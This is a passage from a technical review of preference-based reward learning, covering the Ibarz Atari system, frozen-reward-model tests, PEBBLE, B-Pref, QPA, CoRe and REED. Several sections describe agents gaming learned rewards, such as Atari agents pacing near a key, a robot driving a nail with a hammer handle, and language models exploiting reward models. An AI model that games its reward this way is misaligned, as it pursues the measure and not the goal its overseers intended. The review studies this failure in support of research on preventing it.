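Ibarz and colleagues kept the main safeguards from 2017, including the adjustable penalty on large weights, dropout and the correction for labelling errors. They also added random noise to the input pixels, which makes it harder for the network to recognise a clip by its exact appearance, and a loss term that penalises the square of each predicted reward. With noiseless synthetic labels, this term keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

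The 2018 system also used one reward model instead of the 2017 system's ensemble of three, and it kept every label instead of training on only the latest 3,000.

Ibarz and colleagues checked how well the reward model fitted its labels by comparing its training loss with the lowest possible loss. This minimum is above zero because even a perfect model has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on a tie. The loss came fairly close to the minimum in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, because the score rises continuously and two nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The agent still learned to play Enduro well, since the reward model had learned to recognize important events such as crashes.

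### Computing rewards at the last moment

The policy algorithm is deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), an extension of the deep Q-network (DQN). It has no separate policy and critic. One network estimates Q(o, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation o, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. At first it picks a random action 10 per cent of the time, but this falls to 1 per cent by the end of the first round. In simplified form, each update moves Q(o, a) towards

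target = r + γ max Q(o′, a′)

where r is the reward, o′ is the next situation and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′.

The replay buffer holds the agent's latest million steps, which cover ten rounds, along with all the recordings. It stores situations and actions but not rewards. Whenever the algorithm draws a batch of 32 steps for an update, the current reward model computes their rewards. Stored rewards would come from about ten different versions of the reward model, and the Q-network would train on a mixture that matched none of them.

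Suppose the reward model lowers its reward for a move from 0.08 to −0.04 after training on new labels. If the best value in the next situation is 2.0 and γ is 0.99, the target falls from 2.06 to 1.94 the next time the algorithm draws that step from the replay buffer, even if the agent hasn't repeated the move. An on-policy algorithm would learn about the change only from new play, so a replay buffer can be an advantage when the reward changes, as long as its rewards are current.

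The alternative is to recompute every stored reward after each update of the reward model, as *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does for a traffic-control agent. In the Atari system, both methods would give the same rewards, because the reward model doesn't change within a round. They would also cost about the same. A round has 25,000 updates of 32 steps each, or 800,000 sampled steps, against a million in the buffer. (Some updates add up the rewards of three steps, which makes sampling somewhat more expensive.)

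The Q-network takes time to adjust to fresh rewards. Its targets use value estimates from an older copy of the network, which the algorithm replaces every 8,000 steps, or about 12 times per round. Each replacement lets a changed reward affect the estimates up to three steps further back, so in one round the change reaches roughly 40 steps back, or further if the network generalises between similar situations. With γ = 0.99, rewards 100 steps ahead still carry more than a third of their full weight, so the Q-network may not have fully adjusted to one reward model when the next arrives. This is probably harmless as long as a few new labels change the reward only a little.

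### Scores

Without recordings, the 2018 system can be compared with the 2017 one on six games. All scores below come from synthetic labels.

| Game | Ibarz and colleagues, 6,800 labels | Ibarz and colleagues, 3,400 labels | Christiano and colleagues, 5,500 labels | Christiano and colleagues, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
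| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

The Q-learning agent is far ahead in Enduro and Breakout, the 2017 agent is far ahead in Beamrider, and the order in Qbert depends on the number of labels. The comparison can't show whether alternating between the two networks is better than training both at the same time, because the systems also differ in their policy algorithm, their number of reward models and the way they choose clips. Reward learning did work with both systems, which use very different kinds of reinforcement learning.

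Recordings helped most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Enduro, the recordings hurt performance because the expert played relatively badly. The algorithm keeps pushing the value of the expert's action above the others by a margin of 1, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the predicted reward. Gradually removing this push helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

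Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the labellers tried to guide the agent. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which do not lower the game score, and the agent became passive.

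The agent did badly at Seaquest even with synthetic labels. Trained with recordings and automatic labels that favour the expert's clips, it scored 500, while the same algorithm scored 12,400 when trained on the true score. The player commands a submarine that has to resurface from time to time, but the agent never learned to resurface. The system had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agent gained more reward by using the extra time to shoot enemies than it lost to the penalty.

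### Sharing weights, and other changes that failed

When Ibarz and colleagues shared weights between the policy and the reward model, or copied weights from the policy to the reward model, training became unstable. Sharing early layers seems an obvious way to reduce the number of labels needed, since both networks must learn to interpret the same images from scratch and the policy gets far more training data. Earlier work had also found that training the same layers for several purposes can help.

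They do not explain why. With shared weights, every policy update also changes the predicted reward, even without new labels. The reward would then change 25,000 times per round instead of staying fixed, and the two networks' objectives would no longer be separate. Copying keeps the networks separate between copies, but the copied layers have adapted to predicting Q-values, and the reward model's last layers have not adapted to the copied ones. The reward may therefore jump after each copy. Both explanations are guesses, and the paper gives no figures for these runs. The failure is a reason to be cautious about simple forms of sharing, but it doesn't rule out sharing in general. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) mentions a recent language-model method that feeds the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) into the reward model.

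Adding the agent's action to the reward model's input did not improve performance either, so the final version uses only images. Four stacked frames may already show most of what an action does.

Using early layers from a network pretrained on photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. A method for learning from unlabelled images had little effect on that number and caused more instability.

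### The frozen reward model

For the side experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent's reward was therefore good from the start and never changed, which might be expected to make its task easier than the original one.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside their reward models. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that training both networks together is not a problem in itself, and the result suggests that a changing reward does little harm to the policy.

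In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, a clear case of reward exploitation. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's training loss had been close to the minimum, so a good fit to the labels did not rule out exploitation.

The likely cause is bad timing in the predicted rewards. Predicted and true rewards generally agreed better over stretches of 1,000 steps than over stretches of 25. Suppose picking up a key is worth 1 point, but the reward model spreads that point over the ten steps in which the player approaches the key. An agent that picks up the key and moves on gets the right total, but one that walks back and forth in front of the key can keep collecting reward without ever picking it up.

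Ibarz and colleagues argue that joint training closes such loopholes, because once the agent exploits one often enough, the behavior appears in the clips and people can rate it lower. During joint training, they saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

New labels that correct the reward model may be only part of the explanation. In joint training, each version of the reward model is used for 100,000 steps, while the frozen one is used for 50 million. Successive versions are similar, but a loophole that depends on small errors might disappear before the agent has learned to use it, even without labels that correct it. New labels also become scarce, with only about five per round added to a store of nearly 6,800 near the end of a run. Continuing to retrain the reward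 model without adding labels could separate the two effects, but Ibarz and colleagues do not report doing this.

### Training new policies on finished reward models

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is a small study that focuses on the frozen-model test, first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. McKinney and colleagues train a policy and a reward model together, freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it from random initial weights, and measure how well the new policy does on the true reward.

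The main task is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses some for large movements. SAC trains the policies, and the system recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer after each update of the reward model. Every run uses 2,000 synthetic labels, collected in 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the original policy trains, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they did ten reward-learning runs and then trained five new policies on each finished reward model, for 50 retrainings per setting.

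As the original policy trained longer, it improved, but new policies trained with its reward model got worse. A researcher who looked only at the original policy's performance would have picked the reward model from 8 million steps, which was the worst one for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of clips is the cause. A run of 1 million steps collects labels every 20,000 steps, and a run of 8 million steps collects them every 160,000. At 40 labels per round, the short run gathers about 1,600 labels from the policy's first 800,000 steps, while the long run gathers about 200. In one 8-million-step run, they found the clips were concentrated on good running, and they think too few showed the transition between good and bad running. A new policy starts out running badly, and the reward model has little data on bad running.

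The original policy also started from random play, but it trained with an earlier version of the reward model. While the policy was bad, the clips showed bad play, so people labeled the differences that mattered at that stage. Later versions of the reward model only had to tell good running from slightly better running. This makes the 2017 practice of dropping the oldest labels look riskier, because those labels cover random play, which is where a new policy starts.

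The clip explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not test it, for example by adding early clips back to the long runs. In a small grid world, training the original policy for longer did not noticeably harm new policies.

A larger grid world, with 20 by 20 cells, shows a different kind of failure. It has an inside room and an outside room with a narrow gap between them, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, and few clips showed the outside. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The reward model had accidentally given some outside cells a high reward, and the policies that did badly went there.

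With an ensemble of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Each model makes different mistakes where it has no data, and averaging their predictions reduces these errors. If the five errors were independent, their average would typically be about 45 per cent (1/√5) the size of a single model's error. Reducing the largest errors matters most, because an optimal policy seeks the highest predicted reward. In this grid world the researchers computed the new policy directly instead of training it by trial and error, so it could not miss a falsely high reward.

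The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped their own ensemble after it failed to help choose clips, but that kind of test can't show whether an ensemble helps later policies. McKinney and colleagues tried the ensemble only in the grid world, so it may not help in HalfCheetah or Atari.

### Does joint training repair the reward model or hide its faults?

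Ibarz and colleagues see the frozen-model failures as a reason to keep people labelling while the agent trains. McKinney and colleagues think the failures cast doubt on what the method has learned. They argue that if a reward model works only with the policy it was trained alongside, the method has at most learned a policy from preferences and used the reward model as a training aid.

These views are compatible because new labels correct the reward model only in the situations that the current policy reaches. Someone who only wants an agent for one game can keep the policy and discard the reward model, as McKinney and colleagues accept. The reward model's faults matter to anyone who wants to reuse it, for instance with a better algorithm or a larger network.

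The two sets of failures may also have different causes. In the Atari games, the predicted reward rose as the score fell, so the agents were exploiting errors in the reward model. For HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues report only the true reward. If the predicted reward was high, the new policies were exploiting errors too. If it was also low, they never learned the behaviour that the reward model favours, and broader data or better exploration might be enough to fix that.

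Varied data alone does not seem to guarantee a reusable reward model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on clips from 20 saved versions of expert agents, which they used to make the data varied. They then used the reward models unchanged to train new PPO agents. They tried six kinds of simulated feedback, including comparisons. Some kinds produced agents as good as the expert in three of ten environments, but results were clearly worse in others, such as Swimmer and Ant. They did not train policies and reward models together, so we can't tell from their results whether joint training would have done better.

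The most encouraging retraining results come from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). Their method uses comparisons to learn a correction to a human-written reward function. Each comparison is between a trajectory from the current policy and one from a fixed reference policy. The researchers repeated a test from McKinney and colleagues by training new policies, with new random seeds, on the corrected rewards. These policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing.

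It probably helps that the reference policy keeps ordinary behaviour in the data however good the current policy becomes, and that the written reward still gives some guidance where no labels exist. Even so, the insulin policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies had during reward learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the original. This advice is sensible, but it means that the corrected reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

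Freezing the reward model can also harm a policy that has already been trained. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet was updated offline using scores from a frozen reward model called Robometer. After the update, failures involving the wrong object rose from 1 to 7 in 32 attempts. These numbers are small, but the increase is consistent with the Atari results.

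Retraining a reward model on the exploits that researchers have found may not prevent further exploitation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that this failed in language-model experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing. A language model can vary its output in far more ways than an Atari agent with 18 actions, so fixing one exploit may leave it with many others.

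## PEBBLE: reusing old experience when the reward model changes

The 2018 Atari agent could learn from old play because its replay buffer held no rewards, and the current reward model computed them for each batch. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a system for simulated robots, stores rewards but recomputes all of them after each update of the reward model. It combines this relabelling with soft actor-critic (SAC) and a period of exploration before the first label. The system was designed to need fewer human labels. On-policy algorithms need long runs, which Lee and colleagues argue puts a larger burden on the people who supervise the training.

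A run has five steps.

1. The policy explores for 10,000 steps without any labels, and earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the replay buffer and collects preference labels for them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
4. The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer.
5. The policy acts, and SAC updates the critic and the policy on random batches from the buffer.

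On the locomotion tasks, steps 2 to 5 repeat every 20,000 environment steps, or about 20 episodes, and each segment has 50 steps. With a budget of 1,400 labels for the two-legged Walker or the running Cheetah, each session collects 140 labels, so the budget runs out after about 200,000 environment steps. The four-legged Quadruped has twice as many sessions, each collecting half as many labels. Once the labels run out, the rest of the run is in effect ordinary reinforcement learning on a frozen reward model.

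### Exploring before the first label

An untrained policy moves at random, so its early clips look much alike and are hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues solved this with recordings of an expert, but recordings are often difficult to get. PEBBLE instead trains the policy on a reward for novelty:

novelty reward = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s is the current state, s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among all the states in the replay buffer, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The reward is 0.69 when that distance is 2 and −2.3 when it is 0.1. The program divides these rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation.

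The formula approximates the entropy of the visited states, −E[log p(s)], which is high when the agent spreads its time over many states. In a space of q dimensions, the density p around a state is roughly proportional to 1/d^q, where d is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. So −log p is about q log d plus a constant, and raising the average log distance raises the entropy.

In Lee and colleagues' pseudocode, the main loop receives the explored states and the policy from the exploration phase, but not the critic. This makes sense because a critic trained on novelty rewards would estimate future novelty instead of future predicted reward. The 10,000 exploratory steps stay useful because the first relabelling replaces their novelty rewards with predicted ones, and SAC can then train on them. PPO could keep only the policy, because it needs fresh data from the current policy.

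### The networks

PEBBLE uses an ensemble of three reward models. Each has three layers of 256 leaky ReLU units and trains with a learning rate of 0.0003. The policy and critic have layers of 1,024 units for locomotion and 256 for manipulation, and a later version of the code uses two layers of 1,024 units for locomotion. For the Walker, whose state and action together have 30 numbers, this gives a reward model about 140,000 weights and a network that estimates Q-values about 1.1 million, so the reward model is much smaller, as it was in 2017.

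A tanh function keeps each predicted reward between −1 and 1. Without this bound, the predictions could keep growing, because noiseless labels don't determine the scale of the reward. The bound also keeps the discounted sum of predicted rewards between −100 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

### What old rewards do to the critic

SAC's critic learns by minimising the average, over steps drawn from the replay buffer, of

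[Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)]²

where s′ is the next state. Its value is

V(s′) = average of [Q̄(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

over actions a′ that the current policy π might take there. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, and α is the weight of SAC's bonus for randomness.

In this loss, r is the only stored value that goes out of date. The record that action a led from s to s′ stays true because the simulated physics doesn't change, and a′ comes from the current policy. When the reward model changes, relabelling updates r to match.

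Suppose the next state has a value of 10 and γ is 0.99. If the stored reward is 0.2, the critic's target is 0.2 + 9.9 = 10.1. If the latest reward model gives that step 0.8, the target should be 10.7. When half the similar steps in the buffer have the old reward and half have the new one, the critic minimizes its squared error by predicting 10.4, which is wrong under both reward models.

A stale reward affects the policy through the critic, because the policy moves towards actions with high Q-values and never uses the reward directly. If another action in the same state has a value of 10.5, the policy will tend to choose it as long as the critic's estimate for the first action is 10.1 or 10.4, even though the current reward model favours the first action.

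On the locomotion tasks, relabelling also takes less compute than predicting rewards each time steps are drawn for an update. SAC draws 1,024 steps per update and makes one update per environment step, so it draws about 20 million steps between labelling sessions. Predicting rewards as the steps are drawn would therefore take about 20 million predictions from each reward model. Relabelling takes one prediction per stored step from each model, or about 200,000 when the last labels arrive on the Walker. In the Atari system, the two methods take about the same amount of compute because the system used small batches and updated less often.

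Relabelling doesn't correct the critic itself. In the example, the critic learned its estimate of 10 for the next state from old rewards, so even the target of 10.7 combines a new reward with an old estimate. As in the Atari system, new rewards take many updates to spread through the estimates.

Suppose every step's reward rises by 0.6. In a task that never ends, the true values rise by 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60, but the first new targets rise by only 0.6. With PEBBLE's settings, every second update moves the copy Q̄ 0.5 per cent of the way to the current critic. Even if the critic always fitted its targets perfectly, its estimates would have risen by only about 24 after 20,000 updates, when the next session changes the reward again. The harm in practice is probably smaller than this example suggests, because the critic adjusts to a uniform rise more slowly than to any other change, and a uniform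 rise doesn't affect which action is best. PEBBLE discards the critic after exploration, when the reward changes completely, but its pseudocode includes no later reset.

### PEBBLE against Preference PPO

For comparison, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and called their version Preference PPO. It has the same reward model as PEBBLE and, like the original, chooses clips by disagreement. All labels in these tests were synthetic, and each result comes from ten runs.

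On Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even in runs with 2,100 labels. Comparing each method with the RL algorithm it uses, trained on the true reward, is fairer than comparing the two methods' scores directly, because SAC may be better than PPO at these tasks. Adding the exploration phase to Preference PPO helped on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk.

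PEBBLE also matched SAC on six simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks from Meta-world and outperformed Preference PPO on all of them. But these tasks took many more labels. Lee and colleagues allowed 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window or door, and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors took in 2017, 50,000 labels would take about 42 to 69 hours.

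Lee and colleagues tested the effects of relabelling and exploration on one task, Quadruped-walk, with 1,400 labels and ten runs. They started from the off-policy agent without either part. Relabelling improved its performance significantly, and adding exploration made it learn faster and reach a higher final performance. They attributed the second gain to more varied clips, which may lead to a better-shaped reward. The extra experience in the buffer could also have helped. Because they added exploration only after relabelling, the results don't show what exploration would achieve without it.

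PEBBLE normally chooses pairs by entropy, so it picks those with a predicted probability close to one half, even if the three reward models agree. On Quadruped, both this method and choosing pairs by disagreement between the models beat random selection. Neither helped on Walker and Cheetah. On the manipulation tasks, both generally helped with the harder tasks but made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window. This is better evidence for choosing clips by uncertainty than the Atari experiments gave, though only for difficult tasks.

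Lee and colleagues also taught agents some behaviours by comparing one-second clips themselves, with at most an hour of labelling. Hopper learned to backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas it had needed 900 in 2017. Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200, and the researchers could choose which leg it waved. As in 2017, these behaviours had no score, and the researchers judged the results by eye.

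In PEBBLE's Walker experiment, the agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both. The hand-written reward allowed the one-legged gait, but people could easily correct it because it looked odd in the clips.

### Imperfect teachers

The synthetic labels in these tests were always right. The same three researchers and Anca Dragan built the *B-Pref* benchmark partly to study what happens when labels are sometimes wrong. It simulates six teachers, each departing from perfect answers in at most one way.

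| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher true total |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities and a rationality constant of 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it |

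The threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average return over a segment of that length, so it rises as the policy improves. The Myopic teacher judges a segment almost entirely by its final steps. In a 50-step segment, the tenth step from the end has 39 per cent of the weight of the last step, and the first step has less than 1 per cent.

This comparison is also fairer to the older method, because both algorithms explore first and choose clips by disagreement. PEBBLE still did better in most cases, by a large margin on the manipulation tasks. So its advantage doesn't come only from exploring first or choosing clips by entropy.

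On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better results than the Oracle. A likely reason is that the Oracle gives the same answer whether one clip is slightly better or much better, so the loss pushes apart the predicted total rewards of two nearly identical clips, while a tie label keeps them close. If this is right, people who label clips should be able to answer "about the same", as they could in 2017.

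Both algorithms often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Lee and colleagues tried to fix this by softening the labels, so that a preference counts as 0.95 against 0.05 instead of 1 against 0. The gain was marginal in a test on the Walker with 500 labels and five runs. They present the idea as following Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 correction changes the predicted probability instead of the label. In the earlier example, the reward model scores clip A 5 points higher and the labeller presses B by mistake. The plain loss then pushes with a strength of 0.993, softened labels with 0.943, and the 2017 correction with 0.107. Softening barely weakens the push from a wrong label, which may be why it helped so little.

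The timing of labels mattered less. In most of the tasks, asking for more labels early in the run, as both Atari systems did, or asking for more later brought no large gain over asking for the same number in every session.

### Clips of behaviour that the policy has abandoned

The replay buffer contains behaviour from much earlier policies, so labelling clips drawn from it may improve the reward model in places that the current policy never visits. On-policy systems don't have this problem. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that it wastes a large share of the labels.

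The first demonstration is a toy task in which an agent starts at the point (1, 1) on a plane and should reach (10, 10) as fast as possible, moving by up to 1 in each direction per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. PEBBLE gets only eight labels, one per session, each comparing two segments of five steps. Whether the program chose segments at random or by disagreement, most of them lay outside the region that the current policy visited. The agent learned much better when the program chose only from recent behaviour.

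The same thing happened on Walker and Cheetah tasks. Hu and colleagues calculated that the current policy was unlikely to produce the clips PEBBLE selected. Choosing recent clips instead, with no other change to PEBBLE, raised this likelihood and improved performance considerably.

Their full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes several changes.

- It picks clips at random from the agent's latest ten trajectories on most tasks. The version of PEBBLE that they compare it with uses the latest 100.
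- Half of every batch for the critic and policy comes from the same ten trajectories, and the other half from the whole buffer.
- From each labelled pair, it cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets (35 to 45 steps instead of 50) and gives them the same label.
- It has one reward model instead of three.

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so ten trajectories cover 10,000 steps, half the interval between labelling sessions on Walker and Cheetah. Every clip taken from them therefore shows behaviour recorded after the previous reward model update.

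An error bound explains why Hu and colleagues changed the batches as well as the clips. Let ε be the average error of the predicted reward on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let α be the critic's average error in estimating returns under that predicted reward. (This α has nothing to do with SAC's bonus.) The critic's error relative to the true reward is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

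With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can make the critic wrong by 1.0. Labels on recent clips reduce ε where it matters. The second term is the error that remains after relabelling, and training more often on recent steps is meant to reduce it. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the distribution of visited states is the same one step later, so the bound is best used as a guide to which errors matter, as Hu and colleagues present it.

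They tested QPA with synthetic labels and five runs per task, and compared it with PEBBLE and SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE that uses the reward model's own confident predictions as extra labels. The table gives the average true return at the end of training.

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
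| Walker-walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk, 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Walker-run, 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah-run, 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah-run, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Cheetah-run, 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |

QPA is ahead in every row, and its lead over PEBBLE is large. Its lead over SURF is less certain, since most of the standard deviations for the three preference-based methods are above 100. PEBBLE looks much weaker here than in 2021 because it has far fewer labels. Its smallest budget on the Walker in 2021 was 400 labels.

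Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time and found that choosing recent clips helps by itself and works best together with the new batches. The snippets usually helped. They also tried drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the clips from the whole buffer, in case older behaviour contained something good that the policy had missed, but this made performance worse.

They use misalignment to explain why choosing clips by uncertainty so often fails to beat random selection, and cite the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues as an example. The explanation is more convincing for PEBBLE. It doesn't fit the Atari results well, because the 2018 system already took its clips from the latest round of play, and choosing among them by disagreement still didn't help.

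QPA also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. On the Quadruped tasks, it initially learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once the labels ran out. A reward model that is accurate only around the current policy becomes less reliable as the policy changes. McKinney and colleagues found that new policies learned poorly from a reward model trained mostly on clips from a policy that already ran well, and QPA deliberately narrows the range of clips. QPA suits someone who wants to keep the policy and can continue labelling, but it may not suit someone who wants to reuse the reward model. Hu and colleagues did not train new policies on their finished reward models, which would have tested this.

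### CoRe: two rewards on separate schedules

Many later systems keep PEBBLE's loop and replace one part of it. REED, for example, changes what the reward network learns. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a system for robotic manipulation, changes where the reward comes from. It sums two rewards, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5.

The formal reward is a short program written by a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. For sweeping a cube into a hole, the program might reward keeping the cube close to the hole and the hand close to the cube. The residual reward comes from a neural network that takes images of the scene as input, and is supposed to capture what the program misses. The policy takes positions and angles as input rather than images.

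A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labels preferences by comparing pairs of short videos. The system uses these labels to train the residual network and to choose between candidate programs. In each search, the language model writes four programs, and the system keeps the one whose total rewards agree with the most stored labels. This is fast because it requires no policy training. It also avoids a loophole that Ni and colleagues found when they chose programs by task success, where the robot learned to drive in a nail with the handle of the hammer.

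On the Meta-world tasks, the system collects 20 labels and updates the residual network every 4,000 steps, and it searches for a better program every 25,000 steps. After either update, it relabels the whole replay buffer. Otherwise, the buffer would hold rewards summed from many different combinations of old programs and old residual networks. The system reaches its limit of 500 labels after 25 sessions, about 100,000 steps into the 500,000-step run, so most of the training again uses a reward that gets no new labels.

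CoRe keeps SAC, the ensemble of three reward models and the tanh function from PEBBLE. It drops the exploration phase because the formal reward gives the policy a useful training signal from the start. It picks clips at random from the replay buffer, apparently without favouring recent ones.

Another addition assigns credit to individual steps within a clip. The vision-language model estimates how far the task has progressed in each of a few frames, and the system converts these estimates into a weight for every step of the clip. An extra term in the loss pushes the predicted rewards to follow the same pattern over time. The Bradley-Terry loss alone pushes the rewards for all steps of a clip equally, so the extra term adds information that a plain comparison lacks. On Peg Insert, where the arm has to pick up a peg and push it into a hole, the residual reward alone led to success in 36 per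 cent of attempts with this term and in none without it.

"Residual" is a slightly misleading name. In Ni and colleagues' loss, the network fits the labels by itself, without subtracting what the formal reward already explains. The two rewards can therefore overlap, and their sum counts any shared features twice.

The combination still works well. Over seven Meta-world tasks with three runs each, CoRe succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 99.3 per cent for SAC trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. The formal reward alone averaged 83 per cent after four rounds of improvement, and the residual reward alone 59 per cent. In the hammer task, the formal and residual rewards reached 54 and 49 per cent separately and 98 per cent together.

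CoRe used 500 labels where PEBBLE was allowed up to 50,000, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Ni and colleagues moved the robot's hand closer to the object at the start of each episode, and their language model had a description of the task.

The labels were not very accurate. Judged by actual progress on the task, the vision-language model preferred the better video in 51.5 per cent of cases and the worse one in 15.0 per cent, and gave no preference in the rest. The system drops these last cases, so about 23 per cent of the remaining labels are wrong. That is more than twice the error rate at which PEBBLE often did badly in *B-Pref*. The formal reward probably makes up for much of this, because choosing between four programs takes only a rough majority of correct labels, while a neural network can also fit the wrong ones. The residual reward did much worse without the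 program.

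## Reward networks that learn dynamics, read histories or report uncertainty

The reward models described so far learn mainly from labelled clips and give each step a single number that depends little on earlier steps. Several later designs change the reward network but barely change the policy algorithm. Most of the evidence for them comes from synthetic labels, but Preference Transformer, REC and a 2026 model that learns from people's stated reasons also used human labels.

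### Learning from steps that nobody labelled

With 50 labels on pairs of 50-step segments, a reward model trains on at most 5,000 labelled steps. On PEBBLE's Walker schedule, the replay buffer holds about 200,000 steps by the time the last label arrives. The unlabelled steps still record what each action led to. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) introduce REED, which uses these steps to train most of the reward network. They argue that people probably judge the outcomes of actions, so a reward network that can predict outcomes should generalise better from a few labels.

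PEBBLE's reward network takes the state and action together, whereas REED's first passes each through its own small layer. For the Walker, these layers output 20 numbers for the state and 10 for the action. REED then joins the two outputs and passes them through three layers of 256 units. As in PEBBLE, a final layer with a tanh function turns the result into the reward. Another layer uses the same result to predict the next state, in the encoded form that the state layer produces. The state has its own layer because encoding the next state together with the next action would make the reward function depend on the policy.

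The extra loss is self-supervised, which means that the recorded experience supplies the right answers. Let ŷ be the predicted encoding of the next state and y the actual one, both reduced to a few numbers by a further layer. One version of REED, called distillation, uses

loss = −cos(ŷ, y)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Training treats y as fixed, so the gradient changes only the prediction. The contrastive version asks the network to pick out the true next state from other states in the batch. In simplified form,

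loss = −log [exp(cos(ŷ, y)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(ŷ, yₖ)/τ)]

where the sum runs over all the candidates yₖ and τ is 0.005. Suppose there are two candidates, and the true one has a cosine of 0.99 and the other 0.98. Dividing by τ turns the gap of 0.01 into a gap of 2, so the network gives the true state a probability of 0.88.

This sensitivity matters when states look alike. On the Meta-world manipulation tasks, the average cosine similarity between observations was 0.9. A network can then achieve a low distillation loss by giving every state the same encoding and ignoring the action. The distillation version often collapsed this way when the input was positions and angles. The contrastive version did not, because a constant encoding can't separate the true next state from the others.

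REED starts each labelling session by training a dynamics predictor. For the Walker, it makes 20 passes over the recorded steps, then copies the predictor's shared layers into the reward model. The rest of the session is the same as in PEBBLE. Ibarz and colleagues found that sharing weights between the reward model and the policy made training unstable. REED instead shares weights between the reward model and the dynamics predictor, and updates them only during labelling sessions, so the reward stays fixed while SAC trains the policy.

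REED's best-known results are for PEBBLE with 50 labels. With REED, PEBBLE reached 83 per cent of the performance achieved with the true reward on Quadruped-walk and 66 per cent on Walker-walk, compared with 38 and 21 per cent without it. All the labels were synthetic, and each figure averages ten runs.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Distillation REED, 50 labels | Contrastive REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
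|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Walker-walk | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

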